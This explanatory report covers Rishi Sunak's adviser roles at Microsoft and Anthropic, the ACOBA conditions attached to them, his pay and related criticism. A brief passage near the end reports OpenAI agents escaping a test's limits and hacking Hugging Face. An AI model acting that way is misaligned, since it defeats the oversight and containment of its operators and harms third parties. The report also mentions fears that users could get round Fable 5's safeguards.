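# Rishi Sunak's adviser roles at Microsoft and Anthropic after Downing Street

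## Sunak's AI policy as prime minister, 2023 to 2024

Rishi Sunak, UK prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, became a paid senior adviser in October 2025 to two US companies, Microsoft and Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. He was still a member of parliament. The appointments drew notice because as prime minister he had decided how far the UK would regulate such companies and had set up the government body that tests their models.

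### The white paper of March 2023

On 29 March 2023, Sunak's government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, that based its AI policy on five principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Instead of creating a new AI regulator, the government would have existing regulators apply the principles in their own fields, at first without a legal duty to do so. Central government would keep a few tasks, such as monitoring whether the scheme worked and assessing risks across the economy.

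Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, argued in the foreword that legislating too early could place undue burdens on businesses. The government also thought that rigid legal requirements would slow its response to changes in the technology. It wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Donelan gave the example of a chatbot, which carries very different risks when summarising a long article than when giving medical advice, even if the same model does both.

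That reasoning works well for finished products, such as a diagnostic tool that a medical regulator can judge. It is much less clear which existing regulator would be responsible for a general-purpose model, like those made by Anthropic and OpenAI, before anyone has put it to a particular use.

The government expected, when parliamentary time allowed, to place regulators under a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles, though it would drop the idea if the voluntary arrangement worked well enough. Its 2024 response to the public consultation, published under the same title, kept the same approach. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted in *United Kingdom: Government confirms principles-based approach to regulating AI* that there would be no new regulator, legislation or penalties "at this time", and that the principles would not be binding. Sunak left office in July 2024 without passing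 an AI law.

### The speech of 26 October 2023

By the autumn of 2023 Sunak had turned to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. On 26 October, a week before the summit, he spoke at the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. The government published a paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI the same day, based partly on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023).

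In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. He said terrorists could use it to spread fear and destruction, and criminals could use it for cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity could lose control of AI altogether. He quoted a statement, signed by hundreds of AI experts earlier that year, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He then said that this was not something to lose sleep over "right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen.

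Sunak argued that governments should test AI models because the only people checking the models' safety were the organisations that built them. He said these organisations did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and were competing to build the best ones fastest. The country should therefore not rely on them "marking their own homework", a phrase he used again in 2026. He also argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

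Sunak said the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He gave as reasons a presumption in favour of innovation, which he called a point of principle, and the difficulty of writing "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". The government would build its own expertise first. It had already put £100 million into a taskforce on AI, and Sunak now announced an AI Safety Institute that would examine and test new types of model for harms ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. He also argued that leadership in safe AI would bring jobs and investment to the UK.

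After the speech, one expert told the Science Media Centre, a UK press office for science, that the plans would identify problems over time without "any actual mechanism to limit their potential harm". The expert added that Sunak had said AI firms should not mark their own homework, yet seemed content to let them continue. The expert also thought the focus on frontier models was too narrow, because simpler systems already on sale carried most of the same risks.

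The complaint about companies marking their own homework has force, but Sunak's second reason also deserves some weight. In 2023 nobody had a settled method for deciding whether a frontier model was safe, and a detailed legal standard might well have aged badly. That is a reason to avoid detailed standards, but not a reason to avoid requiring companies to hand over models for testing. A government can require this without knowing in advance what the tests will find, and Sunak gave no argument against such a legal power in his speech.

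### The Bletchley Park summit and the AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. It produced two main texts, which had different backers.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Sunak had defended inviting China in an earlier speech, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. The governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. They gave the developers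 of such models "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies based on it, while accepting that national approaches might differ. The declaration contains no deadline or means of enforcement, and it commends a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to governance, wording close to that of Sunak's white paper.

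The second text, on testing, came out of a smaller session on 2 November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the parties as ten countries, the EU and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The parties include both of Sunak's later employers but not China. The UK government (2023) reported in its press release that governments and companies agreed they both had a role in testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for harms to national security, safety and society. They also agreed that governments had a role in ensuring that outside testing took place.

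Reactions were mostly positive. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) quoted Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, as saying Sunak deserved "enormous credit" for bringing governments together. The forum is an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and Microsoft. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, was one of three civil society representatives present. Kak praised the testing commitments but warned that the world risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors".

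Ministers told the UK Parliament that the summit had also commissioned a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Sunak had proposed something similar in October, modelled on the UN's climate science panel.

The AI Safety Institute, launched around the summit, was the most lasting result inside the UK government. (The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.) It could test models before or after release, carry out research and share its work with other countries. Because Sunak's government passed no AI law, the institute had no legal power to demand a model, set binding standards for models, delay a release or fine anybody, and companies decided which models it could test. Sunak had been open about this in the October speech, where he said that AI companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to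 their models". He treated that trust as a national advantage, and it was one, since no other government had equivalent access.

### Recorded dealings with Anthropic and Microsoft

Two sets of documents bear on how well Sunak knew his later employers. One is a pair of letters from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which advised former UK ministers and senior officials on new jobs until it closed in October 2025. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Microsoft and ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic both have annexes that draw on what Sunak and the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, told the committee. The other set is the quarterly list of ministers' outside meetings. The government published six of these for Sunak under the title *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings*, covering January to March 2023, April to June 2023, July to September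 2023, October to December 2023, January to March 2024 and April to June 2024. Six entries concern Anthropic, Microsoft, or the people and companies that ACOBA grouped with Microsoft:

| Date | Organisation | Purpose in the official list |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2023 | OpenAI | AI in public services; demonstration of a model that handles more than text |
| 15 February 2023 | Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, Breakthrough Energy | Launch of Cleantech for the UK |
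| 24 April 2023 | Microsoft UK and 19 other organisations | Informal talks with business leaders on growth through innovation |
| 24 May 2023 | DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI | Roundtable on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI |
| 12 October 2023 | Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, Breakthrough Energy | Sustainable energy, the Global Investment Summit and AI |
| 8 April 2024 | OpenAI | AI safety |

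Sunak told ACOBA that he had met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the May 2023 roundtable but had held no one-to-one meetings with the company. The Cabinet Office confirmed that there had been no one-to-one meeting. According to a joint statement published on the day of the roundtable, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), Sunak and the heads of the three companies discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", along with voluntary safety measures and possible international regulation. The chief executives agreed to work closely with the £100 million taskforce.

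The annex to the Microsoft letter seems to contradict the Anthropic letter's count of one roundtable. ACOBA listed a meeting there with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind on 24 April 2023, a month before the roundtable. The official list for that quarter has only DeepMind on 24 April, and gives the meeting's purpose in almost the same words ACOBA used for all three companies. The three appear together only on 24 May. The most likely explanation is a copying error in the Microsoft letter, in which case the Anthropic letter's count is correct. The same annex has a blank entry for 28 March 2024. The official list has a call to DeepMind that day to sound out a possible nominee for an honour, and nothing involving Microsoft or Anthropic.

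Both companies took part in the Bletchley session on testing, which has no entry of its own in these lists, and Sunak told ACOBA that he might have come across them at other large events. The "one meeting" with Anthropic therefore means one entry in the official list, and does not rule out further contact at such events.

The official list records only one meeting with Microsoft itself, the April gathering of twenty organisations. ACOBA also noted a visit to Microsoft's headquarters in February 2022, when Sunak was chancellor of the exchequer, the UK finance minister. The other contacts it listed under Microsoft were less direct. It cited "one-to-one meetings with Bill Gates", who co-founded the company but left its board in 2020, while the Cabinet Office described a one-to-one video in which an AI system asked the questions, and discussions with the Gates Foundation on climate and sustainability.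 OpenAI is a closer link, since Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in it, and Sunak met OpenAI both separately and alongside others.

ACOBA did not apply that reasoning to Anthropic, which had partnerships with Google and Amazon. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined both partnerships and found that they fell outside its merger rules. Sunak met Google's parent company or its UK arm three times between May 2023 and April 2024, once to discuss the white paper and "regulatory guardrails", and met Amazon twice. ACOBA listed most of these meetings in its Microsoft letter, as contact with other technology companies, but left them out of its Anthropic letter. The meetings are weak evidence of closeness to Anthropic, but if contact with OpenAI counts towards Microsoft, they should count towards Anthropic.

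The letters also need correcting on Microsoft's £2.5 billion investment. ACOBA wrote in the body of the Microsoft letter that Sunak announced it at the AI Safety Summit, but in the annex that he announced it at the Global Investment Summit, a gathering of business leaders at Hampton Court Palace. The annex is right. The sum appears in the UK government's *Prime Minister unveils £29.5bn of investment at historic Global Investment Summit* (2023), dated 27 November, more than three weeks after Bletchley. The confusion is understandable, because the government introduced the pledge as "following the success" of the safety summit. Sunak made the same connection in City AM's *Microsoft's £2.5bn investment in UK data centres is a 'turning point'*, saying that the UK had started the global conversation on AI that month and that the investment was further evidence of its leading role.

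In *Our investment in AI infrastructure, skills and security* (2023), published on 30 November, Microsoft promised to spend its own money over three years on data centres in London and Wales, with possible expansion into northern England, and to bring more than 20,000 advanced AI chips to the UK by 2026. It also promised to train a million people in AI skills and to collaborate with the AI Safety Institute. In January 2024, Sunak announced an AI Opportunity Forum to encourage private companies to adopt AI, and the government included Microsoft in it.

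Sunak told ACOBA that he had made no commercial, policy or regulatory decision specific to Microsoft. The Cabinet Office thought some of his decisions had probably affected the company, given the breadth of a prime minister's responsibilities, but that he was unlikely to have been directly involved in its government contracts. It knew of no decision specific to Anthropic, whose agreements with the government all came after he left office. ACOBA did not think anyone could reasonably believe that he had acted in expectation of either adviser role.

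Sunak's government chose not to legislate on AI models, but it did pass a law under which Microsoft could face new restrictions on its cloud business. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which became law in May 2024, lets the CMA designate companies with entrenched power in a digital market and impose rules of conduct on them. A CMA investigation into cloud computing later recommended that the authority give priority to considering Microsoft and Amazon Web Services for designation.

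## The October 2025 appointments and their conditions

Sunak's two adviser roles became public on 9 October 2025, when ACOBA published its letters of advice on them. Sunak said he was "delighted" to be working with two of the world's leading technology firms, according to the BBC's *Sunak takes advisory roles with Microsoft and AI firm Anthropic*. Anthropic welcomed him in a statement to the news agency AFP, saying his experience would give it "valuable strategic perspective", according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK's ex-PM Sunak lands roles at Microsoft, Anthropic* (2025).

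### How ACOBA handled the applications

Former ministers had to ask ACOBA about any job, paid or unpaid, they wanted to take within two years of leaving office. Under ACOBA's guide for departing ministers, updated in July 2024, the applicant filled in a form describing the job and any relevant dealings in office. ACOBA then asked the top official of the applicant's old department (the Cabinet Office, for a former prime minister) to check the account and suggest safeguards. The committee reached a majority view and sent provisional advice, and it issued the final letter only once the applicant had agreed to the conditions. It then informed the employer and published the letter when the job was announced or taken up.

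Sunak must therefore have accepted the conditions before he received either final letter. Six committee members considered both applications. ACOBA sent the Anthropic letter in September 2025 and the Microsoft letter in October, according to *Sunak, Rishi*, its index of advice to him. They were the sixth and seventh letters in the index, after letters about other jobs, such as a senior advisory role at the bank Goldman Sachs.

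ACOBA looked only at the integrity of government and did not endorse jobs or judge whether the pay was suitable. It could attach conditions, recommend a delay beyond the usual three months, or advise that a job was unsuitable. The Ministerial Code, the government's rules of conduct for ministers, required Sunak to follow its advice, though ACOBA could not enforce it. The UK government closed the committee on 13 October, four days after the letters came out.

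The guide also said that a former minister who had made decisions directly affecting a company, or who held sensitive information useful to it, should normally stay out of the sector they had overseen. ACOBA did not raise this stricter expectation in either letter. It may have thought the expectation did not apply, since nobody had identified any such decision or information. The expectation was also hard to apply to a former prime minister, who had overseen every sector. ACOBA noted that some overlap with Sunak's time in office would probably arise "with almost any outside role".

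### The roles and the pay

Sunak told ACOBA that both jobs were paid and part-time, and that both involved giving senior managers "high-level strategic perspectives" on macroeconomic and geopolitical trends. He compared the Anthropic role to an internal think tank. The Microsoft role was also meant to be internal, but it included speaking at the annual Microsoft Summit and other events. He said neither job would involve contact with the UK government or advice on UK policy.

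Sunak told ACOBA that Anthropic approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition. He argued that he suited the job because of his 14 years in financial services, his business degree from Stanford and his understanding of world affairs, rather than his time in office. Under ACOBA's guide, a return to a former profession counted as lower risk. The committee recorded Sunak's argument in the annex to its letter but did not rely on it. That seems right, since a former investor who had never been prime minister would have known much less about geopolitics.

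MPs must declare outside earnings in the Register of Members' Financial Interests. UK Parliament (2026) published Sunak's entry for his Anthropic pay in January, and UK Parliament (2026) published the one for Microsoft in August:

| | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | £741,735 in money | 3,547 shares, valued at £373,000 |
| Contract year | 9 October 2025 to 9 October 2026 | 26 September 2025 to 26 September 2026 |
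| Estimated hours | 96 | 70 |
| Pay per estimated hour | About £7,700 | About £5,300 |
| Date registered | 5 August 2026 | 9 January 2026 |

Pay for the two jobs totalled about £1.1 million for roughly four working weeks. Goldman Sachs paid Sunak a similar sum for his first six months there, according to his full entry published by UK Parliament.

The Anthropic figure is out of date. Sunak based it on the company's private valuation when the contract began, which works out at about £105 a share. The shares now have a market price because Anthropic has since floated on the Nasdaq stock exchange, as Lake (2026) reported in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*. They also vest over the year, so Sunak received them in stages.

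Sunak registered the Anthropic role as beginning on 9 October, but the share agreement as beginning on 26 September. ACOBA told applicants not to sign a contract before its final decision. It sent its letter about the Anthropic role in September but has not published the day, so the records do not show whether the letter or the share agreement came first.

Sunak told ACOBA that he would give his pay from both companies to The Richmond Project, a charity that aims to improve number skills among children and adults. He set it up with his wife, Akshata Murty, and is a trustee. He said he would not "personally financially benefit" from the Microsoft job. The register partly supports the pledge. Both entries show the pay going to a charity through Sunak himself, but neither names the charity. The form also doesn't distinguish between a donation already made and one still to come. Goldman Sachs,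 by contrast, pays its fee directly to a charity.

If Sunak carries out the pledge in full, he makes no money from the jobs, although a charity he helps to run does. ACOBA still classed both roles as paid because its guide counted a job as unpaid only if it brought no remuneration of any kind. The donation also has little bearing on the risks the committee had to assess, since Microsoft and Anthropic receive the same advice from a former prime minister whether or not he keeps the fee.

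### How ACOBA weighed the risks

ACOBA examined whether the jobs might be a reward for past decisions, whether Sunak could bring the companies inside information, and whether he could give them unfair access to government. The first two tests are long-standing, and the Institute for Government's *Jobs after government* also describes them. The third test in the UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for ministers*, as updated in October 2025, is whether anything else about the minister's old role could cause public concern.

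ACOBA cleared Sunak in both cases of the concern that the job was a reward for decisions he made in office. It noted that his government's competition law could hurt Microsoft, while some of his other policies might be seen as indirectly benefiting the company or the sector. It made a similar remark about Anthropic. The finding is sound within its limits, but the test can only detect favours to a particular company. It cannot take account of Sunak's decision not to legislate on AI models, which spared every developer the cost of complying with such a law.

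The information risk had shrunk with time. Sunak had been out of office for 14 months, the government had changed, and ministers had since published new policies, including an AI action plan in January 2025. The Cabinet Office knew of nothing specific he had learned in office that would now give either company an unfair advantage. Sunak also said that he no longer had access to sensitive information that could help Microsoft, though this is a weaker point because the concern is what he remembers. But ACOBA wrote that it was hard to show that everything he had known was now obsolete, and it called his promise not to advise on specific UK policy matters "significant".

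ACOBA was most concerned about unfair access. Both companies had an interest in government policy, and technology companies were lobbying hard while governments decided how to regulate AI. ACOBA concluded that if Sunak initiated any contact with the government for either company, it would be "impossible to mitigate the risk of perceived lobbying".

Microsoft had far more money at stake than Anthropic. In October 2024 it signed a memorandum with the government's purchasing agency that set prices and terms for public bodies. ACOBA's letter valued this at about £9 billion over five years in one place and at £1.4 billion a year, or £7 billion over five years, in another. The Cabinet Office, which assessed Sunak's application, was planning to move from Google's office software to Microsoft's. On 17 September 2025, weeks before the appointment became public, Microsoft pledged to invest £22 billion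 in the UK, almost nine times the sum Sunak had announced in 2023. Microsoft also faced a regulatory decision on cloud computing, which ACOBA expected the competition authority's board to consider in early 2026.

Anthropic's formal ties to the government were newer and looser. It signed a memorandum with the government in February 2025, seven months after Sunak left office. The memorandum is non-binding, and ACOBA gave no monetary value for it. It covers the possible use of Claude in public services, advice on deploying AI responsibly, data on AI's effects on jobs, and support for British start-ups. Anthropic also agreed to work closely with the AI Security Institute, which Sunak founded, on testing AI capabilities and security risks. In July 2025 the company joined a government-led research project on AI safeguards. Access to government therefore mattered to Anthropic less for present sales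 than for future rules and its relationship with the institute that tests its models.

Neither letter mentions the other job. The omission is commercially notable because Anthropic competes with OpenAI, in which Microsoft was the largest investor. But ACOBA's remit covered only conflicts with Sunak's former role in government, so any conflict between the two employers was a matter for them and Sunak.

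### The five conditions

ACOBA attached almost identical conditions to both jobs. The only condition without a time limit bars Sunak from disclosing privileged information or using it to benefit himself or the companies. He may still use the skills and experience he gained in office. This distinction is hard to enforce for a geopolitical adviser, because a judgement about how China will approach AI might come from years of general experience or from a classified briefing, and outsiders could not easily tell which.

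The other four conditions applied for two years from his last day as a minister. One barred him from lobbying the UK government or its arm's length bodies for the company, its parent companies, subsidiaries, partners or clients. He also could not use his government contacts, even indirectly, to influence policy or win funding for them. His colleagues could still lobby, and he could meet ministers socially or on party business as long as he did not lobby them. ACOBA's guide also allowed former ministers to share factual information openly, including in opinion articles, and to accept a government invitation to a meeting. The condition did not cover foreign governments.

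Sunak was also barred from advising on bids or contracts connected with the UK government. The Microsoft letter also barred him from giving such advice on the company's behalf, wording that the Anthropic letter does not include. The restriction mattered more for Microsoft because of its large public contracts. He could still advise on sales to private customers or other countries. It is less clear how the condition applied to Anthropic's memorandum, which is neither a bid nor a contract.

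The fourth condition limited each role to strategy, macroeconomics and geopolitics. Even on those subjects, Sunak could not advise on matters that were not yet public, or on public matters where his part in a policy or regulatory decision would create a conflict. Advising Anthropic on whether the UK should now pass an AI law would presumably have broken this condition, because as prime minister he had decided against such a law. It is less clear whether advice on American or EU law would have broken it, and in practice Sunak and the companies had to judge that themselves.

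Finally, he could not initiate any engagement with the UK government on either company's behalf. This went further than the lobbying ban because it covered even a call to a minister in which he asked for nothing. He could still reply if the government contacted him first, although he had told ACOBA that he would have no contact with the government. He could also raise AI with ministers on behalf of his constituents, provided he was not acting for the companies.

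The Cabinet Office had also proposed, for both jobs, that Sunak should not advise clients or investors with whom he had had material dealings as prime minister. ACOBA left this out of its conditions without giving a reason. The omission probably made little difference, because Sunak was supposed to work with the companies' own leaders and would have needed fresh advice from ACOBA or its successor before taking a job with one of their clients or investors. ACOBA was stricter than the Cabinet Office about matters from his time in office. The department wanted to stop him advising on those that were still undecided or secret, while ACOBA also restricted advice on some that were already public.

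Both companies gave written assurances. Microsoft promised to comply with the Business Appointment Rules, to keep Sunak's role separate from work that would breach the conditions, and not to have him lobby the UK government or advise on UK policy. It said it had a "robust system" for handling conflicts of interest. Anthropic was a little more specific, promising that other senior staff, such as members of its policy team, would deal with the government. It also said it had set up internal procedures to ensure compliance. In their letters, neither company explained how these systems worked or provided for anyone outside the company to check them.

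### When the conditions ended

Under the Rules, conditions can last for at most two years after a minister leaves office, regardless of when the minister takes the job. Sunak left office on 5 July 2024, so the four time-limited conditions ended in early July 2026, just under nine months after the appointments became public. If he had joined the companies after the minimum three months, the same conditions would have applied to him for up to 21 months. The delay made his inside knowledge more out of date, but it also used up most of the time in which ACOBA could restrict what he did.

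Both contract years ran beyond that date, Anthropic's by nearly 12 weeks and Microsoft's by about three months. During those weeks, the Business Appointment Rules no longer prevented Sunak from lobbying ministers for either company or advising on government contracts. The companies' assurances had no stated end date, but they were given to support conditions that had lapsed. His Microsoft pay appeared in the register a month after the conditions ended. The sterling figure uses the exchange rate of 31 July 2026, which suggests he was paid around that time.

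### The separate rules for MPs

As an MP, Sunak was subject to a second set of restrictions, which did not lapse in July 2026. *The Code of Conduct together with the Guide to the Rules* (House of Commons, 2023) bars MPs from starting or joining parliamentary proceedings or official meetings that would bring a financial or material benefit to anyone who pays them. The ban covers past and expected payments as well as current ones. It applies to Commons debates and to meetings with ministers, officials or other MPs.

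This rule is in some ways stricter than ACOBA's lobbying condition, because it bars an MP from taking part in such a meeting even if somebody else arranges it, but it applies only where the organisation would benefit. An MP paid by an AI company may still speak in a debate on AI, even one that could affect the company, if they declare the interest and do not seek to benefit the company. Giving the money to charity does not obviously change how the rule applies, since Sunak registered both payments as his own earnings before donating them.

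MPs also may not give paid parliamentary advice, such as telling a company how to influence Parliament. Until 2024 the guide to the rules exempted advice on public policy and current affairs, and general advice about how Parliament works. Lucy Powell, then leader of the Commons, argued in a Commons debate that these exemptions could act as loopholes (House of Commons, *Code of Conduct and Modernisation Committee*, 2024). MPs voted to remove them with effect from 25 October 2024, almost a year before Sunak's roles became public.

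It is unclear how far this change reaches. Guernsey Press' *MPs back moves to further restrict them from taking on paid lobbying* (2024) reported that it would prevent MPs from giving advice on public policy. On that reading, paid advice on geopolitical trends and their effect on technology comes close to what the House meant to stop. But the rule still prohibits only "parliamentary advice", and a briefing on US-China relations may have nothing to do with Parliament. ACOBA did not address the question, which lay outside its remit. It reminded Sunak of the ban on paid lobbying and told him that he was responsible for complying with any other rules.

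## Criticism of the roles and later events, to December 2026

Most of the public concern about Sunak's two jobs came from ACOBA's letters and press comment on them. The BBC cited no critic apart from the committee. *Microsoft, Anthropic roles for former UK leader Sunak raise lobbying concerns* (Hersey, 2025) said the appointments had "alarmed" ACOBA. That is too strong, since the committee thought conditions could manage the risks and did not advise against either job. *Rishi Sunak takes on paid adviser roles at Microsoft and AI firm* (Barber), published by the left-wing news site Left Foot Forward, was harsher. Tom Darling, who runs the AI campaign group The New Contract, mentioned Sunak only in passing in a September 2026 article about another of Anthropic's hires.

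### The objections and the replies

The main objection was that a former prime minister would be selling access. ACOBA said there was a "reasonable concern" that the Anthropic job "could be seen to offer unfair access and influence". Barber wrote that Sunak had "cashed in" since losing office. He counted more than £587,000 from second jobs since the 2024 election, before any pay from Microsoft or Anthropic, and ranked Sunak second among MPs, behind the Reform UK leader Nigel Farage. The total included nearly £188,500 for four hours' work at a South Korean media company's event. It also included about £81,000 that Sunak had registered as expenses, so it overstates his earnings.

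Sunak's main reply was what he had told ACOBA, that the jobs were internal and the pay would go to charity. He also said, in a LinkedIn post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), that he wanted to help the companies ensure that the technological shift improved people's lives. Both companies had assured ACOBA that he would not lobby for them.

These replies address concerns about lobbying better than concerns about appearances. A company may gain standing from having a former prime minister as an adviser even if he never calls a minister, and no promise about his conduct can prevent that. But both companies already had good access to the government. Microsoft was one of its largest suppliers, and Anthropic had signed its memorandum with the government months before it hired Sunak. He could therefore add less to their access than to that of a company ministers did not know.

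A separate complaint was that Sunak was still an MP. Barber contrasted his outside work with his promise, at his last prime minister's questions, to spend more time in his Yorkshire constituency. Time is the weaker part of this complaint, since Sunak estimated 166 hours a year for the two technology jobs together, or about three hours a week. He declared 175 hours for his first six months at Goldman Sachs, according to the register history in TheyWorkForYou's *Changes to the Register of Members' Interests*. A defender could also point out that he had stayed in Parliament when many people expected him to leave for California. Ahmed (2026), in *Rishi Sunak is giving advice to CEOs on AI*, called his work "resolutely anchored in the U.K.", with dairy farmers' use of AI among his specialities.

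The conflict of interest is more serious, because Parliament may have to decide whether to regulate companies that pay him. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, then wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough or whether the government was considering new legal requirements (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Commons rules address the conflict by requiring disclosure and banning paid lobbying. Disclosure lets other MPs discount what Sunak says about AI law, but it doesn't remove his interest.

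Nobody seems to have pressed the objection that Sunak was advising two competing firms. The BBC and Barber both reported the two jobs together without remarking on it, and ACOBA's letters record no answer to it from Sunak or either company. The objection has merit because a strategic adviser to Microsoft might learn plans that would interest Anthropic, and vice versa. Anthropic also paid him in shares, so while he was advising Microsoft, he or his charity stood to gain if Anthropic became more valuable. His brief was macroeconomics and geopolitics rather than products, which limits the damage he could do, and confidentiality terms could limit it further. The companies' shareholders are the most exposed. The public has less reason to mind, unless one adviser's view of where AI policy is heading shapes the plans of several large developers at once.

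### Enforcing the conditions

Barber also repeated the old complaint that ACOBA was "toothless". The committee could publish its view that a former minister had broken its conditions, but it could not fine anyone or make them give up a job. The Ministerial Code did not help much either, because a prime minister can sack only serving ministers for breaking it, and Sunak was no longer a minister.

So Sunak and the companies largely policed themselves, and outsiders had no reliable way to detect a breach. Both companies said they had systems for ensuring compliance, and Sunak's reputation as a former prime minister gave him some reason to comply. ACOBA also told him to report any plan to extend or change the Anthropic role, since he might need to apply again, but the committee closed on 13 October 2025, almost nine months before the conditions ended.

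Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had announced ACOBA's closure in July 2025 and promised a tougher system. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over the cases of former ministers, including Sunak. The Civil Service Commission, which oversees civil service appointments, took over those of former senior officials. Its website now carries some of ACOBA's last cases, such as *Senior Advisor, SC Strategy* (2025), about a job for the former official Sir Philip Barton.

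Under the new system, the government expects a former minister who seriously breaks the rules to repay their severance payment, normally three months of their ministerial salary. That would be small next to the £1.1 million that Sunak registered from the two companies. The penalty also came in after he had agreed to his conditions, and it is unclear whether the adviser could have applied it to him.

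Darling thought the replacement was still too weak. In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, he called for a legally required cooling-off period for policymakers who join companies they were meant to regulate. A law could bind people who have left government more easily than a code for ministers can. Darling did not say how long the period should be, and it might not have stopped Sunak, who had been out of office for more than a year when he took the jobs.

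### Contact with the government in 2026

Two press reports from the spring of 2026 show Sunak dealing with the Labour government while the conditions were in force. In March, Ahmed wrote in Fortune that the government was "regularly in touch" with Sunak. Ahmed did not say who in government was involved, what they discussed or who made contact first.

The conditions depended on who started a conversation and for what purpose. Even if ministers called him first, Sunak could not lobby, which ACOBA defined as communicating with the government "with a view to influencing a government decision, policy or contract award/grant" in his own or his employer's interest. According to TheyWorkForYou, he joined an unpaid council advising Ukraine's president on economic renewal in February 2026. If a minister had called him, discussing Ukraine would not have counted as lobbying, but arguing for lighter AI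 rules for Anthropic's benefit would have.

Fortune's sentence is slightly at odds with Sunak's statement to ACOBA that he would have no contact with the UK government, but that statement was about the adviser roles. As an MP and former prime minister, he could hardly have promised to avoid ministers altogether.

The other report, *AI is flattening the jobs market for young people, says Sunak*, came in April from a BBC interview by Islam. Sunak said he had joined forces with David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, to promote investment in the UK technology sector at a recent AI summit. On its face this was no breach, because they were trying to persuade investors, and what they asked for was already government policy. The closest condition is the ban on using government contacts to "secure business funding or otherwise unfairly advantage" the companies. Praising the UK as a place to invest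 does not obviously do that, although Microsoft and Anthropic both had operations there and could benefit from a friendlier business climate. The answer would be different if Sunak had sought the joint appearance on behalf of either company, but Islam did not report that he had.

In the same interview Sunak gave Anthropic credit because the AI Security Institute had been the first to test its new Mythos model. This was favourable publicity for a company that was paying him. But the conditions covered communication with the government and did not stop him praising his employers on television.

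### The US order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, about three weeks before the conditions ended, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic's best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, would be subject to export controls, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers to ensure it complied, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

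Nine days later, the British Asian news and lifestyle site DESIblitz published *Rishi Sunak banned from Company's AI despite Adviser Role* (Manga, 2026), which said Sunak was "reportedly among those blocked". The claim is almost certainly true, but the order itself is better evidence than the article, since it applied to Sunak because he is British, whether he used the models as a customer or as an adviser. The headline is misleading because neither Washington nor Anthropic had singled him out, and Anthropic's American customers had lost access too.

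US officials feared that users could get round the safeguards on Fable 5 and reach the stronger hacking abilities of Mythos 5, according to Koopman's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (2026). Anthropic replied that the evidence showed only a narrow weakness. Downing Street lobbied for several days for a British exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The US lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Britain had no part in imposing or lifting it, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*.

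This time, the British government and Anthropic wanted the same thing from Washington. Sunak still could not have approached UK ministers about it for the company. The lobbying ban covered only the UK government, but ACOBA had limited his job to giving advice, and lobbying American officials would have gone beyond that. According to Koopman, Downing Street and Anthropic's executives made the case. The episode also makes the worry about Sunak's influence in London look less serious, since the American government had the most power over Anthropic.

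### Anthropic's other hires from Downing Street

Anthropic hired at least three people from Sunak's Downing Street operation, including Sunak himself. Liam Booth-Smith, his chief of staff throughout his premiership, joined in June 2025 as chief of external affairs. Booth-Smith had sat in the House of Lords since August 2024, so from the autumn of 2025 Anthropic was paying a member of each house of Parliament. ACOBA had barred him, like Sunak, from lobbying the UK government for two years. This was an odd restriction for a head of external affairs, and it meant that neither man could properly represent the company in Whitehall at that time.

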